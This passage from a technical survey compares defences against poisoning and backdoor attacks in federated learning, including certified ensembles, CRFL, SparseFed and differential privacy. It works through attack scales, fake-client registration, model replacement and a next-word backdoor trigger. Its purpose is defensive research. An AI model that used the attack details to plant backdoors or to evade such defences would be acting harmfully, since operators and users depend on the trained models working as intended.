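FLAME discards updates that point in unusual directions, clips the rest and adds noise. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of clients whose models are most typical by three measures of distance. Median of means averages the updates within random groups of clients and takes the median of the group averages. Unlike the members of an ensemble, these groups all update one shared model, so small shifts in the median add up over the rounds.

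Three of the combinations withstood 8 malicious clients out of 20, and did so again on non-IID data and on MNIST. This is the best current evidence that an uncertified defence can work against an attacker who knows the defence. Their accuracy was 75% to 80%, compared with 83% for the undefended model with one attacker.

However, "held" is generous. Fenaux and colleagues seem to count a defence as broken only when the backdoor works on more than half of the triggered images. Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning still gave the attacker's label to more than a third of these images, whereas four older attacks succeeded about 3% to 4% of the time against the same combination.

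The combinations were also tested only against attacks designed for the filter or robust rule alone. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter or rule is also the best attack on the combination, because both attacks depend on how far the malicious updates deviate from the honest ones. But two updates that deviate by the same distance can differ in how well their backdoors survive fine-tuning. The experiments do not rule out that an attacker could do better by optimising for this survival.

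Someone who favours uncertified defences could reply that real attackers rarely see everyone else's updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, removed that advantage. Their malicious clients do not communicate, do not know which defence the server uses, and see only their own data and the shared models they receive. The attack is untargeted, so it tries to reduce accuracy in general. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

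| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 53.6 |
| Clipped Clustering | 80.1 | 63.2 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 28.4 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 29.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 |

On MNIST, the newer and more elaborate filters did much worse than the plain median, and accuracy fell to about 15% under four of them. An operator who had chosen a defence because it worked well against earlier attacks could have ended up with a nearly useless model.

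FLTrust was again the exception, losing less than nine points to this attack in all eight settings tested. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping a dataset on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server holds no client data. The objection is weaker if the examples come from public sources or from users who agree to share them, as Fenaux and colleagues suggest for their own clean dataset. A harder problem is that the examples have to resemble the clients' data. If they don't, honest clients with unusual data may lose influence along with the attackers.

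FLTrust and the three surviving combinations all rely on clean data that the attackers cannot tamper with. The experiments therefore support uncertified defences mainly for operators who have such data. They give little reason to trust a robust rule against a determined attacker when the server has only what clients send.

### Attacks beyond the certified bound

Certified methods also need experiments to show how they behave when there are more attackers than the certificate allows or when the attackers do something it does not cover.

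How an ensemble performs beyond its certified bound depends partly on how the attackers are spread over the groups. With 1,000 clients in 200 groups and an input on which all the clean models agree, the certificate ends at about 100 attackers, because it is calculated for the case where each attacker lands in a different group. If the hash places them at random, 100 attackers reach only about 79 groups, and it takes about 138 to reach half the groups. If the groups use FedAvg, the attackers control the vote once they reach half the groups, so every such input fails at about the same number of attackers.

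A robust rule inside the groups could delay this considerably. If each group has five clients and 200 of the 1,000 clients are malicious, only about 6% of the groups have a malicious majority. If the median protected every other group, the ensemble would lose hardly any votes, even with twice as many malicious clients as its certificate covers. But two malicious clients among 20 were enough to break the median of means, so an honest majority may not be enough to protect a group's model. Cao and colleagues found that ensembles had an advantage under many attackers, which is encouraging, but the untargeted attacks in that test are several years older than those of Fenaux and Mouri. Neither of these later studies tested its attacks on an ensemble, CRFL or user-level private training, so nobody has yet measured how well certified methods work beyond their bounds against the attacks that broke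 the robust rules.

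## Which attacks each guarantee rules out

The four main guarantees rest on different assumptions about what an attacker cannot do.

| | CRFL | SparseFed | FLCert | User-level privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | Trigger size, for an assumed number of attackers, scale factor, share of poisoned data and number of local steps | Total push on the average update in each round | Number of malicious clients | Number of malicious clients |
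| Arbitrary updates? | No | Yes, after clipping | Yes | Yes, because the server clips them |
| Repeated attacks? | No, one round only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee | Same label for an input | Limited distance between two models, no label | Same label for an input | Same label from the average over many training runs |
| Trust | Server adds noise; attackers keep to the assumed settings | Server enforces clipping; no round has too many attackers | Server keeps groups apart; training is repeatable | Server clips, adds noise and picks clients at random |

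Only FLCert and user-level privacy guarantee a label when malicious clients may send anything in any round.

### The dispute over CRFL

Cao and colleagues assign CRFL a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious client, because in practice such a client can change its data without limit. The CRFL paper, published a year before FLCert, compares CRFL with the first version of FLCert's ensemble. In it, Xie and colleagues object that an ensemble needs hundreds of models and certifies robustness only at the level of clients. They write that CRFL, which keeps the standard training protocol, certifies robustness at the level of features, examples and clients.

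The zero is correct for an attacker who may send anything. In the last round, a client can use model replacement to put the average almost wherever it wants. The server then clips the model by multiplying all its parameters by the same positive number. CRFL's experiments use logistic regression, where this scales every label's score equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. Cao and colleagues used a clipping limit of 15 and noise of 0.01. With these settings, the prediction noise is far too weak to change what the attacker's model predicts, so one client can decide the system's predictions.

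CRFL derives its three certificates from one inequality, which sets a joint limit on the number of attackers, their scale factor, the share of poisoned examples and the trigger size. Solving it for the trigger size gives the feature-level certificate, solving for the share of poisoned examples gives the sample-level one, and solving for the number of attackers gives the client-level one. Each certificate holds only while the other quantities stay fixed. The client-level certificate therefore covers only malicious clients that behave in a prescribed way, which makes it much weaker than FLCert's.

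The scale factor is the hardest of these quantities to justify, because the attacker chooses it and the server cannot see it. In the earlier MNIST example, the radius was 1.29 at a scale factor of 10. At 13 it drops to 0.99, which no longer covers a one-pixel trigger, and at 1,000 it is 0.013. No value is safe to assume, since the attacker can always choose a larger one. If clients report their own data sizes, an attacker can also inflate its averaging weight by overstating its data size.

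The server could remove both assumptions by weighting all clients equally and clipping each client's update, as SparseFed and private training do. Under the same MNIST settings, honest updates have a norm of at most 0.042, so clipping at 0.042 would not affect them. A malicious client could then change its own update by at most 0.084 and, with a weight of 0.05, move the shared model by at most 0.0042. A prediction that wins the vote 0.7 to 0.1 tolerates a shift of 0.008, so for logistic regression it would be safe from anything one client could send in one round. A second attacker or a second attacked round would raise the maximum shift to 0.0084, slightly more than the prediction tolerates.

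CRFL's finer levels do cover a situation that FLCert does not. Suppose that the 20 clients are hospitals with sound training software, but a scanner supplier has tampered with 5% of the images at each one. Every client then counts as malicious, so FLCert certifies nothing. No client scales up its update, so the scale factor is 1, and CRFL's formula gives a radius of 0.64 against all 20 hospitals, or 0.30 if the supplier also changed labels. However, tampered images normally stay in the data throughout training, while CRFL's theorem allows for only one round. If the shifts from successive rounds add up, the changed labels alone exceed the margin after two rounds.

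Xie and colleagues suggest extending the theorem to attacks at regular intervals by applying it once per attack and carrying the resulting difference over to the next. At their noise levels, honest rounds between attacks do not shrink the bound on this difference, so the radius would fall roughly in proportion to the number of attacked rounds. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* reports smaller radii for CRFL when training lasts longer, and attributes this to the attack's persistence.

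The two camps are partly comparing limits on different things. For centralised training, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* separates four limits on the attacker: how many training examples it alters, and how far it changes their features, their labels and the test input. The framework gives the combinations that are safe instead of a single radius. A federated version would also have to limit the number of malicious clients, the number of attacked rounds and departures from the training procedure. CRFL could certify robustness to small changes by many clients, while FLCert could certify robustness to any change by a few. Federated learning has to expect malicious clients that run whatever software they like, so FLCert's limit is more realistic for them.

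### When the input carries a trigger

FLCert's certificate guarantees that the attacked system gives an input the same label as the clean system would. Suppose the input is a picture of a 7 with the attacker's trigger, a small white square, in the corner. If the clean system labels this picture a 7, the attacked system does too, and the backdoor fails. If the square covers part of the digit and the clean system labels the picture a 1, the certificate guarantees a 1.

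The operator does not need to know what the trigger looks like, because the server counts the models' votes on whatever image it receives. But a certificate for an image without the trigger doesn't apply to the same image with the trigger added. The clean models may vote differently on the two images, so the server has to count the votes again.

Cao and colleagues found certified accuracy to be about the same on triggered and ordinary test inputs. They explain that triggers are usually small, to avoid notice, and so rarely change a clean model's prediction. For the motion-sensor data, their trigger sets every twentieth feature to zero. For the Reddit data, the trigger is the phrase "pasta from Astoria is", and the attacker wants the model to predict "delicious" as the next word. A clean model could plausibly make the same prediction, and a certificate would then guarantee the word the attacker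 wants.

An attacker can also search for a pattern that fools clean models without any poisoning. This doesn't violate the certificate, but the model still outputs the wrong label. To rule this out, a proof has to compare the attacked system's label for the triggered input with the clean system's label for the original input. The $f$-divergence framework does this by adding noise to both the test input and the training data, but its guarantee holds only for triggers up to a certain size.

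### Certifying from votes that may already be poisoned

In experiments, researchers calculate certified accuracy from models trained without attackers. Nakada and colleagues, for example, train all their groups on honest clients and then count the votes an attacker would need to change. An operator has only the models it trained, and malicious clients may have taken part in that training.

With disjoint groups, this doesn't change the calculation, because the vote bound holds in both directions. Suppose that 11 groups vote 8 to 3 that a digit is a 7 rather than a 1, and that at most two clients are malicious. They belong to at most two groups, so the other nine models are the same as they would have been without the attack. At worst, both affected models voted for 7 and would otherwise have voted for 1. Without the attack, the vote would then have been 6 to 5, still for 7. With three malicious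 clients, it could have been 6 to 5 for 1.

The certified number of attackers includes the malicious clients that have already taken part. Suppose the clean vote is 6 to 5 and two attackers push it to 8 to 3, perhaps while trying to change the label of some other input. The server calculates a certificate of two, which is correct because the winning label is the same as in the clean vote. But the system may not withstand two more attackers, because all four together could turn the vote into 4 to 7.

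A large lead in the vote does not mean that there are few attackers. If the clean vote is 3 to 8, five malicious clients can reverse it to 8 to 3, and the server then calculates the same certificate of two, but for the wrong label. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the certificate covers at most two malicious clients. The votes don't reveal the problem, so the operator needs some other reason to believe that $m$ is small.

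When the server draws groups at random, the Clopper–Pearson bound relies on the sampled votes being independent. Attackers who know which groups the server drew can coordinate across them, which makes the votes dependent.

CRFL's theorem also starts from votes that attackers may have influenced. Xie and colleagues assume that the model already has a backdoor and derive the condition under which the clean model would have predicted the same label. Their bound still depends on the attackers' scale factor and share of poisoned data, which the server cannot determine from the votes.

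### One attacker with many accounts

In every client-level bound, $m$ is a number of accounts, and one person can control many of them. According to *MPAF* (2022), which shares two authors with FLCert, creating fake clients is much cheaper than taking over real ones. To compromise someone's phone, an attacker has to get past its anti-malware software. To create a fake phone, the attacker needs only a free Android emulator, and has full control of the emulated device. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) also concludes that fake-client attacks are realistic.

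Fake clients can attack without real training data or knowledge of the honest clients' updates. In the attack from *MPAF*, the attacker picks a randomly initialised model that does little better than guessing. In each round, the fake clients send updates that pull the shared model towards that model.

FLCert's hashing does not prevent this. Cao and colleagues point out that users cannot change their IDs after registration, but an attacker can register again. In the earlier example with 500 groups, a lead of 260 votes could withstand 130 attackers. Because some accounts land in the same group, an attacker needs about 150 registrations to reach 131 groups. With about 350, the attacker reaches half of the groups, and even a unanimous vote is at risk.

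Adding honest users does not solve this, because the certificate depends on the number of groups the attacker reaches. An operator has to limit registrations, for example by verifying each user's identity. That is easy for ten hospitals that know one another and much harder for a keyboard app that anybody can install. Differential privacy and SparseFed have the same weakness, since a hundred clipped updates from one person's fake accounts can push the model as hard as a hundred from separate attackers.

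### What all the proofs take for granted

All four methods require the server to follow the protocol. A dishonest server could ignore the votes and return any label. The server also forms the groups or adds the noise, and users cannot tell from a prediction whether it did so correctly. Nakada and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, as do Xie and colleagues for private training.

Secure aggregation addresses a different threat, a server that tries to read clients' data. A server that departs from the protocol can get around that protection too. *Armadillo* (2025), which proposes a secure aggregation protocol, describes an attack in which the server sends different models to different clients. To prevent this attack, clients send a hash of the model they received to the parties that help decrypt the total, and these parties exclude any client whose hash differs from the majority's.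 With FLCert, they would have to compare hashes within each group, because different groups are meant to have different models.

The proofs also assume that the attack does not cause honest clients to join or leave. Otherwise, the attacked run would differ from the clean one by more than $m$ clients. For example, no certificate covers the loss of honest clients when an attacker makes a service so unreliable that users uninstall it.

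The guarantee from private training holds only if attackers can't influence when the server picks them. Panda and colleagues point out that devices take part when they meet certain criteria, which an attacker can fake to be picked in every round. In the MNIST experiments of Xie and colleagues, the $\epsilon$ of 0.63 relies on random selection. For a client that takes part in all three rounds, the same noise gives an $\epsilon$ of about 2.65. The upper limit on $K$ then falls from 4.5 to 1.6, so the guarantee covers one malicious client instead of four, even before counting each replaced client as two changes.

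FLCert-D's proof works with any fixed seeds, even if the attackers know them, but private training needs noise that the attackers cannot predict. If they knew the seed, they could choose each update based on the noise about to be added, and the privacy guarantee would no longer apply. CRFL's prediction noise also has to be independent of the attack.

### When secure aggregation hides the updates

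Secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and does not stop clients from submitting harmful updates, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) stresses. The four methods differ in how well they work under this restriction.

CRFL works unchanged, but the per-client clipping that would free it from its assumption about the scale factor requires checking individual updates.

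FLCert also works if the groups train with FedAvg. The server runs secure aggregation separately in each group and sees only the sum of that group's updates. But small groups provide little privacy. If FLCert hashes 1,000 clients into 500 groups, about 135 groups contain a single client, whose update the server sees in full. In a group of two, each client can work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. Larger groups give clients more privacy but reduce robustness because they leave fewer models to vote.

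The more elaborate versions of FLCert, whose groups use Krum, the median or FLTrust, cannot rely on ordinary secure aggregation because these methods compare individual updates. CARVY-FL cannot rely on it either, because its server sorts clients by the first update each one sends.

SparseFed and private training depend on that clipping. For both, clients can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that a hidden update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. *RoFL* (2021) adds such checks to secure aggregation, and they can limit either the length of the whole update or the size of its largest entry.

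Panda and colleagues sketch a proof for SparseFed in which the client commits to its update and then shows that the sum of the squared entries is at most $L^2$. They did not build the system, but they estimate that a recent smartphone would take less than 30 seconds to produce the proof and that the server could check the limits for 100 clients in 2 milliseconds. In their industry experience, some deployments avoid secure aggregation because of its overhead, and there the server can clip the updates itself.

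A proof of an update's length doesn't show that the client trained honestly or that its data are genuine. SparseFed and user-level privacy don't require either, because their theorems allow any update within the limit. CRFL's published certificate would require proof of the scale factor, the number of local steps and the share of poisoned examples. Clients can also prove that they carried out a training step correctly, according to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking*, but no proof about the computation can show whether an example is poisoned.

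Private training also needs someone other than the clients to add the noise, since malicious clients can leave it out. *PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) solves this with two servers that do not share information. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. An update of 0.4, for example, might become 7.1 and −6.7, although the actual protocol uses whole numbers modulo a large prime. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the two sums together give the total of all the updates without revealing any single one.

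The servers also run a joint calculation that reveals only whether each update is within the clipping limit, and then add the noise themselves. If each server must protect clients from the other, both add the full amount, and the combined noise is $\sqrt{2}$ times what one trusted server would need. Gu and colleagues use the resulting client-level privacy to prove a bound on what malicious clients can achieve. The robustness guarantee therefore holds even when nobody can see an individual update, but only if both servers follow the protocol and never combine the data they receive.

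## How many attackers the guarantees tolerate at realistic scale

The guarantees from FLCert and user-level privacy hold no matter what malicious clients send in any round, as long as the number of malicious clients stays within a limit. In published experiments, the certificates tolerate up to 100 malicious clients out of 1,000 for an ensemble and about four out of 200 for private training. Google trains keyboard models on millions of phones, and researchers disagree about whether the guarantees are meaningful at that scale.

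### Group size sets the limit for an ensemble

An ensemble tolerates the most attackers when all its models agree, so a unanimous vote gives an upper limit for any input. With disjoint groups of $k$ clients there are $n/k$ models, and attackers have to capture half of them. Each attacker captures at most one, so the tolerated share of clients is about

$$\frac{m}{n} \approx \frac{1}{2k}$$

For random groups, the condition that Cao and colleagues derive reduces to a simple requirement when the vote is unanimous: more than half of all possible groups must contain no attacker. If there are many more clients than a group holds, each member of a group is honest with probability $1 - m/n$, and the whole group is honest with probability $(1 - m/n)^k$. Setting this to one half gives

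$$\frac{m}{n} \approx 1 - 2^{-1/k}$$

or about $0.69/k$ for large groups. Neither formula contains the number of clients except as part of the share.

| Clients per group $k$ | Disjoint groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.069% |

Random groups tolerate more attackers because some attackers share a group, whereas the proof for disjoint groups has to cover the case where each attacker is in a different one.

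If the server keeps the number of disjoint groups fixed, adding clients does not raise the maximum number of attackers tolerated. FLCert's experiments used 500 groups both for 1,000 MNIST clients and for 80,000 Reddit users, so either ensemble tolerates at most 250 attackers. That is 25% of the MNIST clients but only 0.31% of the Reddit users. The limit for Reddit will usually be lower still, because models that predict the next word seldom agree unanimously. If 300 of them predict one word and 100 predict another, the certificate covers at most 100 attackers, or 0.125% of the users.

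For random groups on Reddit, Cao and colleagues also used 160 users per group, so that both versions of FLCert would put the same average load on each user. With 500 random groups of that size and 10,000 test inputs, the limit is about 0.39%. Groups of ten would raise it to about 6%, but at least 75,000 of the 80,000 users would not take part in training, and each model would train on about 2,500 posts instead of 40,000.

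### SparseFed's objection

Panda and colleagues argue that ensembles do not scale to cross-device learning. They start from the condition for random groups, assume that a group generally contains 1% of all clients, and conclude that with about 10,000 devices or more, an ensemble provides no guarantee if more than 0.5% of them are malicious.

The objection's arithmetic is roughly right. With 10,000 devices, a group containing 1% of them has 100 devices, and the table gives a tolerated share of attackers of 0.5% for disjoint groups and 0.69% for random ones. For larger populations, the objection understates the problem. If every group contains 1% of the clients, an ensemble tolerates about 50 attackers with disjoint groups and 69 with random ones, whatever the population. With a million devices, that is only 0.005% and 0.007% of them.

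The weak point is the assumption that groups contain 1% of the clients. It fits the MNIST experiment in the 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues, which used groups of ten from 1,000 clients. But the same paper used pairs from 30 clients for the motion-sensor data, and its theorem allows any group size. With groups of ten, an ensemble tolerates up to 5% or 6.7% malicious clients, whether there are 10,000 devices or ten million. A larger population does not require larger groups; the server needs them only if small groups train poor models.

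An ensemble would probably fail SparseFed's own CIFAR-10 test, where 2% of 10,000 devices are malicious, because the devices hold so little data, not for the reason Panda and colleagues give. To tolerate that share, disjoint groups can have at most 25 devices and random groups at most 34. Each device holds five images from a single class, so a group of 25 has 125 images, or about a dozen per class. The chance that it has no images of a given class is about 7%. Models trained on so little data are very unlikely to agree on a photograph.

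### When small groups train useful models

Whether a small group is enough depends on how much data each client has, how evenly the classes are spread and how difficult the task is. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) analyses poisoning attacks on production systems and has two co-authors from Google. It puts the average in cross-device learning at 50 to 1,000 examples per client, so ten phones would have 500 to 10,000 examples in total. The lower number can be enough for MNIST models, since each group of ten clients in the 2021 experiment had about 600 images.

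The clients in that experiment also had very uneven data. Cao and colleagues split the 1,000 clients into ten sets, one for each digit, and sent 90% of each digit's images to its own set. About 35% of random groups of ten clients then contain no one from a given digit's set. Such a group has only about seven images of that digit, compared with 54 for a single client from the digit's set. Certified accuracy was still 83% with ten malicious clients, or 1% of the total. An image needs about 355 of the 500 votes to be certified against ten malicious clients, so most of the models must have been accurate despite the imbalance.

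A few examples of each class probably help a lot. When Nakada and colleagues gave each client only two of the ten digits, hashed groups of five kept certified accuracy above 80% against only 2% malicious clients, although the limit for groups of that size is about 10%. Small groups are therefore most promising when the task is easy or the model starts from good pretrained parameters, and when most groups have some examples of every class.

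On harder tasks, certified methods can lose a lot of accuracy even without attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues list accuracies of 86.6% for plain averaging, 74.2% for the ensemble and 64.1% for CRFL on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. They left both certified methods out of their attack experiments, citing the loss of accuracy and the memory clients would need.

### Why private training tolerates so few

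Xie and colleagues report that private training tolerates four attackers out of 200 clients, or 2%, the same share as an ensemble with disjoint groups of 25. But the formula for $K$ contains only the privacy parameters and the model's confidence, so adding clients does not by itself allow more attackers.

In an ensemble, each attacker reduces the lead by at most two votes, however many attackers there are. Under group privacy, the possible damage multiplies with each additional attacker. Even if $\delta$ is zero, tolerating $m$ attackers requires the top label's confidence to be more than $e^{2m\epsilon}$ times the runner-up's. With $\epsilon = 0.63$, this ratio is about 3.5 for one attacker, 12 for two, 150 for four and 300,000 for ten. The number of attackers tolerated grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so even a much more confident model tolerates few more.

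Xie and colleagues set $\delta$ to about $n^{-1.1}$, so a larger population makes $\delta$ smaller and raises the largest possible $K$ slightly. With $\epsilon$ still at 0.63, going from 200 clients to a million raises this maximum from 4.5 to about 12, but the tolerated share of clients falls from 2% to about 0.001%.

A larger population can raise the number of tolerated attackers more if the server also uses more clients per round. When the server averages ten times as many updates, it can add ten times as much noise with the same effect on the model. The added noise lowers $\epsilon$, and with tight accounting the tolerated number of attackers can grow in proportion to the noise. However, an operator may prefer to forgo this benefit and leave the noise unchanged to get a more accurate model.

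### Where the limits are too pessimistic

The ensemble limits assume that one attacker captures its whole group. This is realistic for a group of two that uses plain averaging, but less so for a group of 160 Reddit users whose server clips every update. If someone proved that capturing a group takes at least two attackers, the limit for Reddit would double to 500 users, or 0.63%. Existing theorems for robust aggregation do not provide such a proof.

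FLCert also assumes that every captured vote goes from the winner to the runner-up. In the earlier example, 500 models gave the winner 350 votes and the runner-up 90, and the certificate covered at most 130 attackers. If the attackers want a backdoor to produce a label with only ten votes, they have to change at least 170 votes. If they only disrupt training, so that captured models vote for many different labels, they have to change about 260. The server can rely on these larger numbers only if it knows what the attackers want, because attackers who don't care which wrong label wins can aim for the runner-up.

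With random groups, estimating the vote shares from a sample weakens the guarantee further. For a unanimous vote on Reddit, training a model on every possible group of 160 clients would allow about 345 attackers, while sampling 500 groups allows about 315. The loss is much greater when votes are spread over many labels. FLCert-P assumes that all the votes the winner didn't get could belong to one rival, so a word with 40% of the votes gets no certificate, even if no other word has more than 5%. With 500 disjoint groups, the same shares (200 votes against 25) would be certified against at least 87 attackers. Next-word prediction has thousands of possible labels, so votes this spread out are probably common.

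### How many phones take part in training

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of the system that trains models for Google's Gboard keyboard. In the older one, phones computed the updates themselves. Training a Japanese language model took 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones per round. Over that time, the servers observed 35.5 million phones that were charging, on Wi-Fi and available for training, but only 8.5 million contributed.

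In the newer system, each phone uploads encrypted training examples. The server computes the updates inside trusted execution environments, isolated hardware areas designed to hide the data even from the operator. For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

Applying the group-size formulas to 17.8 million phones shows what an ensemble would need. These are the largest groups that could tolerate each share of malicious phones, assuming a unanimous vote:

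| Malicious share | Malicious phones | Largest disjoint groups | Number of disjoint groups | Largest random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,780 | 5,000 | 3,560 | 6,931 |
| 0.1% | 17,800 | 500 | 35,600 | 692 |
| 1% | 178,000 | 50 | 356,000 | 68 |
| 20% | 3.56 million | 2 | 8.9 million | 3 |

With only 500 disjoint groups, each would contain 35,600 phones, and the ensemble would tolerate at most 250 attackers, or 0.0014% of all phones. Random groups avoid the need for a huge number of models, because 500 groups of about 630 phones would be enough to certify a unanimous prediction when 0.1% of all phones are malicious. However, at least 98% of the phones would then contribute nothing. The attackers must also not know which phones the server will draw, since 250 malicious phones, each in a different group, could control half of the groups.

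### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues gave the best-known estimates in 2021, based on surveys and discussions among experts. They judged that an attacker could practically control at most 0.1% of clients in cross-device learning if the attack only requires falsifying their data, and at most 0.01% if it requires falsifying their updates. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

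Their argument is mainly about cost. To send false updates, an attacker has to break into each phone's software, and buying phones to do this would cost about $25 each. The attacker would then have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Someone with that much control could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

At $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion installations would cost $2.5 million. But an attacker who wants to corrupt only the Japanese model needs 0.01% of 17.8 million phones, or about $45,000 worth. The older Gboard system also favoured phones that were often available or available at unpopular times, so an attacker could increase its share of contributors by keeping its phones charging on Wi-Fi all day. If it controlled 0.01% of the 35.5 million available phones and all of them took part, they would make up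 about 0.04% of the 8.5 million contributors.

The estimates also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its account checks before it deploys federated learning. If emulated phones can pass those checks, the price of a real phone no longer limits the attacker.

Mouri and colleagues consider much larger shares possible. They say successful attacks typically need 20% of devices, or 200,000 out of a million. They agree that coordinating so many devices would be impractical, but propose malware that attacks independently on each phone. It could spread through malicious apps, compromised software updates or unknown security holes. They cite two Android malware campaigns, Triada and Joker, as precedents. These campaigns show that malware can infect phones without the users noticing, but controlling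 a fifth of the phones that train one model would be much harder.

Even a small share of malicious clients can do damage. With plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4% by falsifying the updates of 0.01% of clients. Clipping each update kept the accuracy loss below one percentage point in most of their tests, even when 1% of clients were malicious. They did not test backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight malicious clients, also 0.01% of the total, for their word-prediction backdoor.

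### What the certificates offer at these numbers

If the estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% are right, SparseFed's objection is much weaker, because even a limit of 0.5% would be several times the share of clients an attacker could control. On Reddit, 0.1% is 80 users, and a word needs a lead of about 160 of the 500 votes to be certified against that many. Against 0.01%, a lead of about 16 is enough. If an attacker can control 20% of clients, only groups of two or three clients can give any guarantee, which rules out most tasks on phones.

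For Gboard, tolerating 0.1% malicious phones would allow disjoint groups of 500 phones. Each group would have 25,000 to 500,000 examples if the estimate of 50 to 1,000 per client applies, which may be enough for some tasks. But Google trained its Japanese model on 17.8 million phones, and no published experiment shows how accurate a vote among keyboard models trained on 500 phones each would be. Training 35,600 such models would also be expensive.

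The privacy settings that Google uses give a much weaker guarantee. For an English model trained on 11.8 million uploads, Daly and colleagues set a privacy budget of 0.232 in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that describes the privacy loss with a single number $\rho$. The standard conversion to $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ is

$$\epsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta = n^{-1.1}$, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, $\epsilon$ is about 4.3. The largest possible $K$ is then 2.6, so the certificate covers at most two phones out of 11.8 million, or one if replacing a client counts as two changes. Using the full privacy profile instead extends the certificate to only about four changes, even with confidences of 99.9% and 0.1%. Google chose this noise to protect users' privacy, and it may be entirely adequate for that, but it provides almost no certified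 protection against poisoning.

CRFL's guarantee doesn't fit the older Gboard system either. CRFL's theorem covers an attack in a single round, but if 0.01% of phones are malicious and each round uses 6,500, about half of the 3,000 rounds will include at least one malicious phone. In the newer system, phones upload examples and the server computes the updates, so an attacker can falsify data but cannot scale up an update or change the number of training steps. The server could therefore enforce these settings, which CRFL otherwise has to assume. The higher estimate for false-data attacks, 0.1%, then applies.

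Ensembles fit cross-silo learning better, because hospitals and banks often have enough data to train in very small groups. Ten hospitals split into five pairs could tolerate two malicious members, or 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks unlikely in this setting, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But one compromised hospital out of ten is 10% of the clients, so the estimates for phones do not apply.

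The certified experiments also used small models. CRFL's logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, and FLCert's network for motion-sensor data has about 211,000. The Gboard models have up to 10 million, which is still small for a language model. FLCert's formula does not include the number of parameters, but a larger model trained from scratch usually needs more data. If the server then needs groups ten times as large, the ensemble tolerates about a tenth as many attackers.

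## What the guarantees cost in communication, training and prediction

Small client groups make an ensemble robust but require many models to be trained, stored and queried. Critics of ensembles, including the CRFL paper, object that they require hundreds of models. Cao and colleagues maintain that FLCert adds no communication or computation for clients. Both claims are true under the conditions of FLCert's main experiment, because the clients divide the training among themselves while the server has to store all the models.

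### How often each client has to train

A client's cost is roughly proportional to the number of rounds it takes part in, since every round means one download, some local training and one upload. Suppose that a single model trains for $T$ rounds and that the server picks a share $\beta$ of the clients each time. A client then takes part $\beta T$ times on average. For an ensemble, let $T_e$ be the number of rounds each group trains for and $\beta_e$ the share of a group's clients that the server picks per round. With disjoint groups, a client belongs to one group and takes part $\beta_e T_e$ times. With $N$ random groups of $k$ clients, it belongs to $kN/n$ groups on average, so it takes part

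$$\frac{kN}{n}\,\beta_e T_e$$

times.

Cao and colleagues give an example on non-IID MNIST data in which each of 1,000 clients takes part in about as many training rounds under FLCert-D as with a single model. The single model trains for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients each time, so each client takes part about 100 times. FLCert-D splits the clients into 500 groups, and each group trains its own model for 100 rounds with all its clients. With 100 malicious clients, FLCert-D's certified accuracy is then 73%, and longer training raises it to 74% at most.

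The groups can stop after 100 rounds because their models converge sooner. Each group's model has to fit the data of only about two clients, whereas the single model has to fit the data of all 1,000. But only a tenth of the clients take part in each round of training the single model, so its 1,000 rounds take no more of a client's time than a group's 100.

The overhead varies greatly with the grouping and the dataset. The table assumes the same 100 rounds per group for random groups of ten on MNIST. For the other ensembles, it uses the numbers of rounds from FLCert's experiments.

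| Training | Calculation | Rounds per client |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one model | 0.1 × 1,000 | 100 |
| MNIST, 500 disjoint groups | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, 500 random groups of ten | 5 × 100 | 500 |
| HAR, 15 disjoint groups | 1 × 200 | 200 |
| HAR, 500 random pairs | 33.3 × 200 | 6,667 |
| HAR, all 435 pairs | 29 × 200 | 5,800 |
| Reddit, 500 disjoint groups | 0.025 × 1,000 | 25 |

On HAR, the motion-sensor data from 30 people, random pairs require 33 times as much work from each client as disjoint groups, but they raise the largest possible certificate from seven attackers to eight. Training on all 435 possible pairs would take less work than training on 500 randomly drawn ones, and it would give exact vote shares.

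### When small groups are no longer free

The equal-cost argument holds only if the single model already uses each client heavily, and phones typically train much less often than that. In the FEMNIST experiment of Panda and colleagues, each of 35,000 devices takes part once, with 35 devices per round. If an operator split them into 500 groups of 70 and still used each device once, a group could train for two rounds with 35 devices or 70 rounds with one. Each device holds about 20 images, so a group's model would see about 1,400 images once each. That seems too few for a network with 40 million parameters to learn to recognize about 60 kinds of character.

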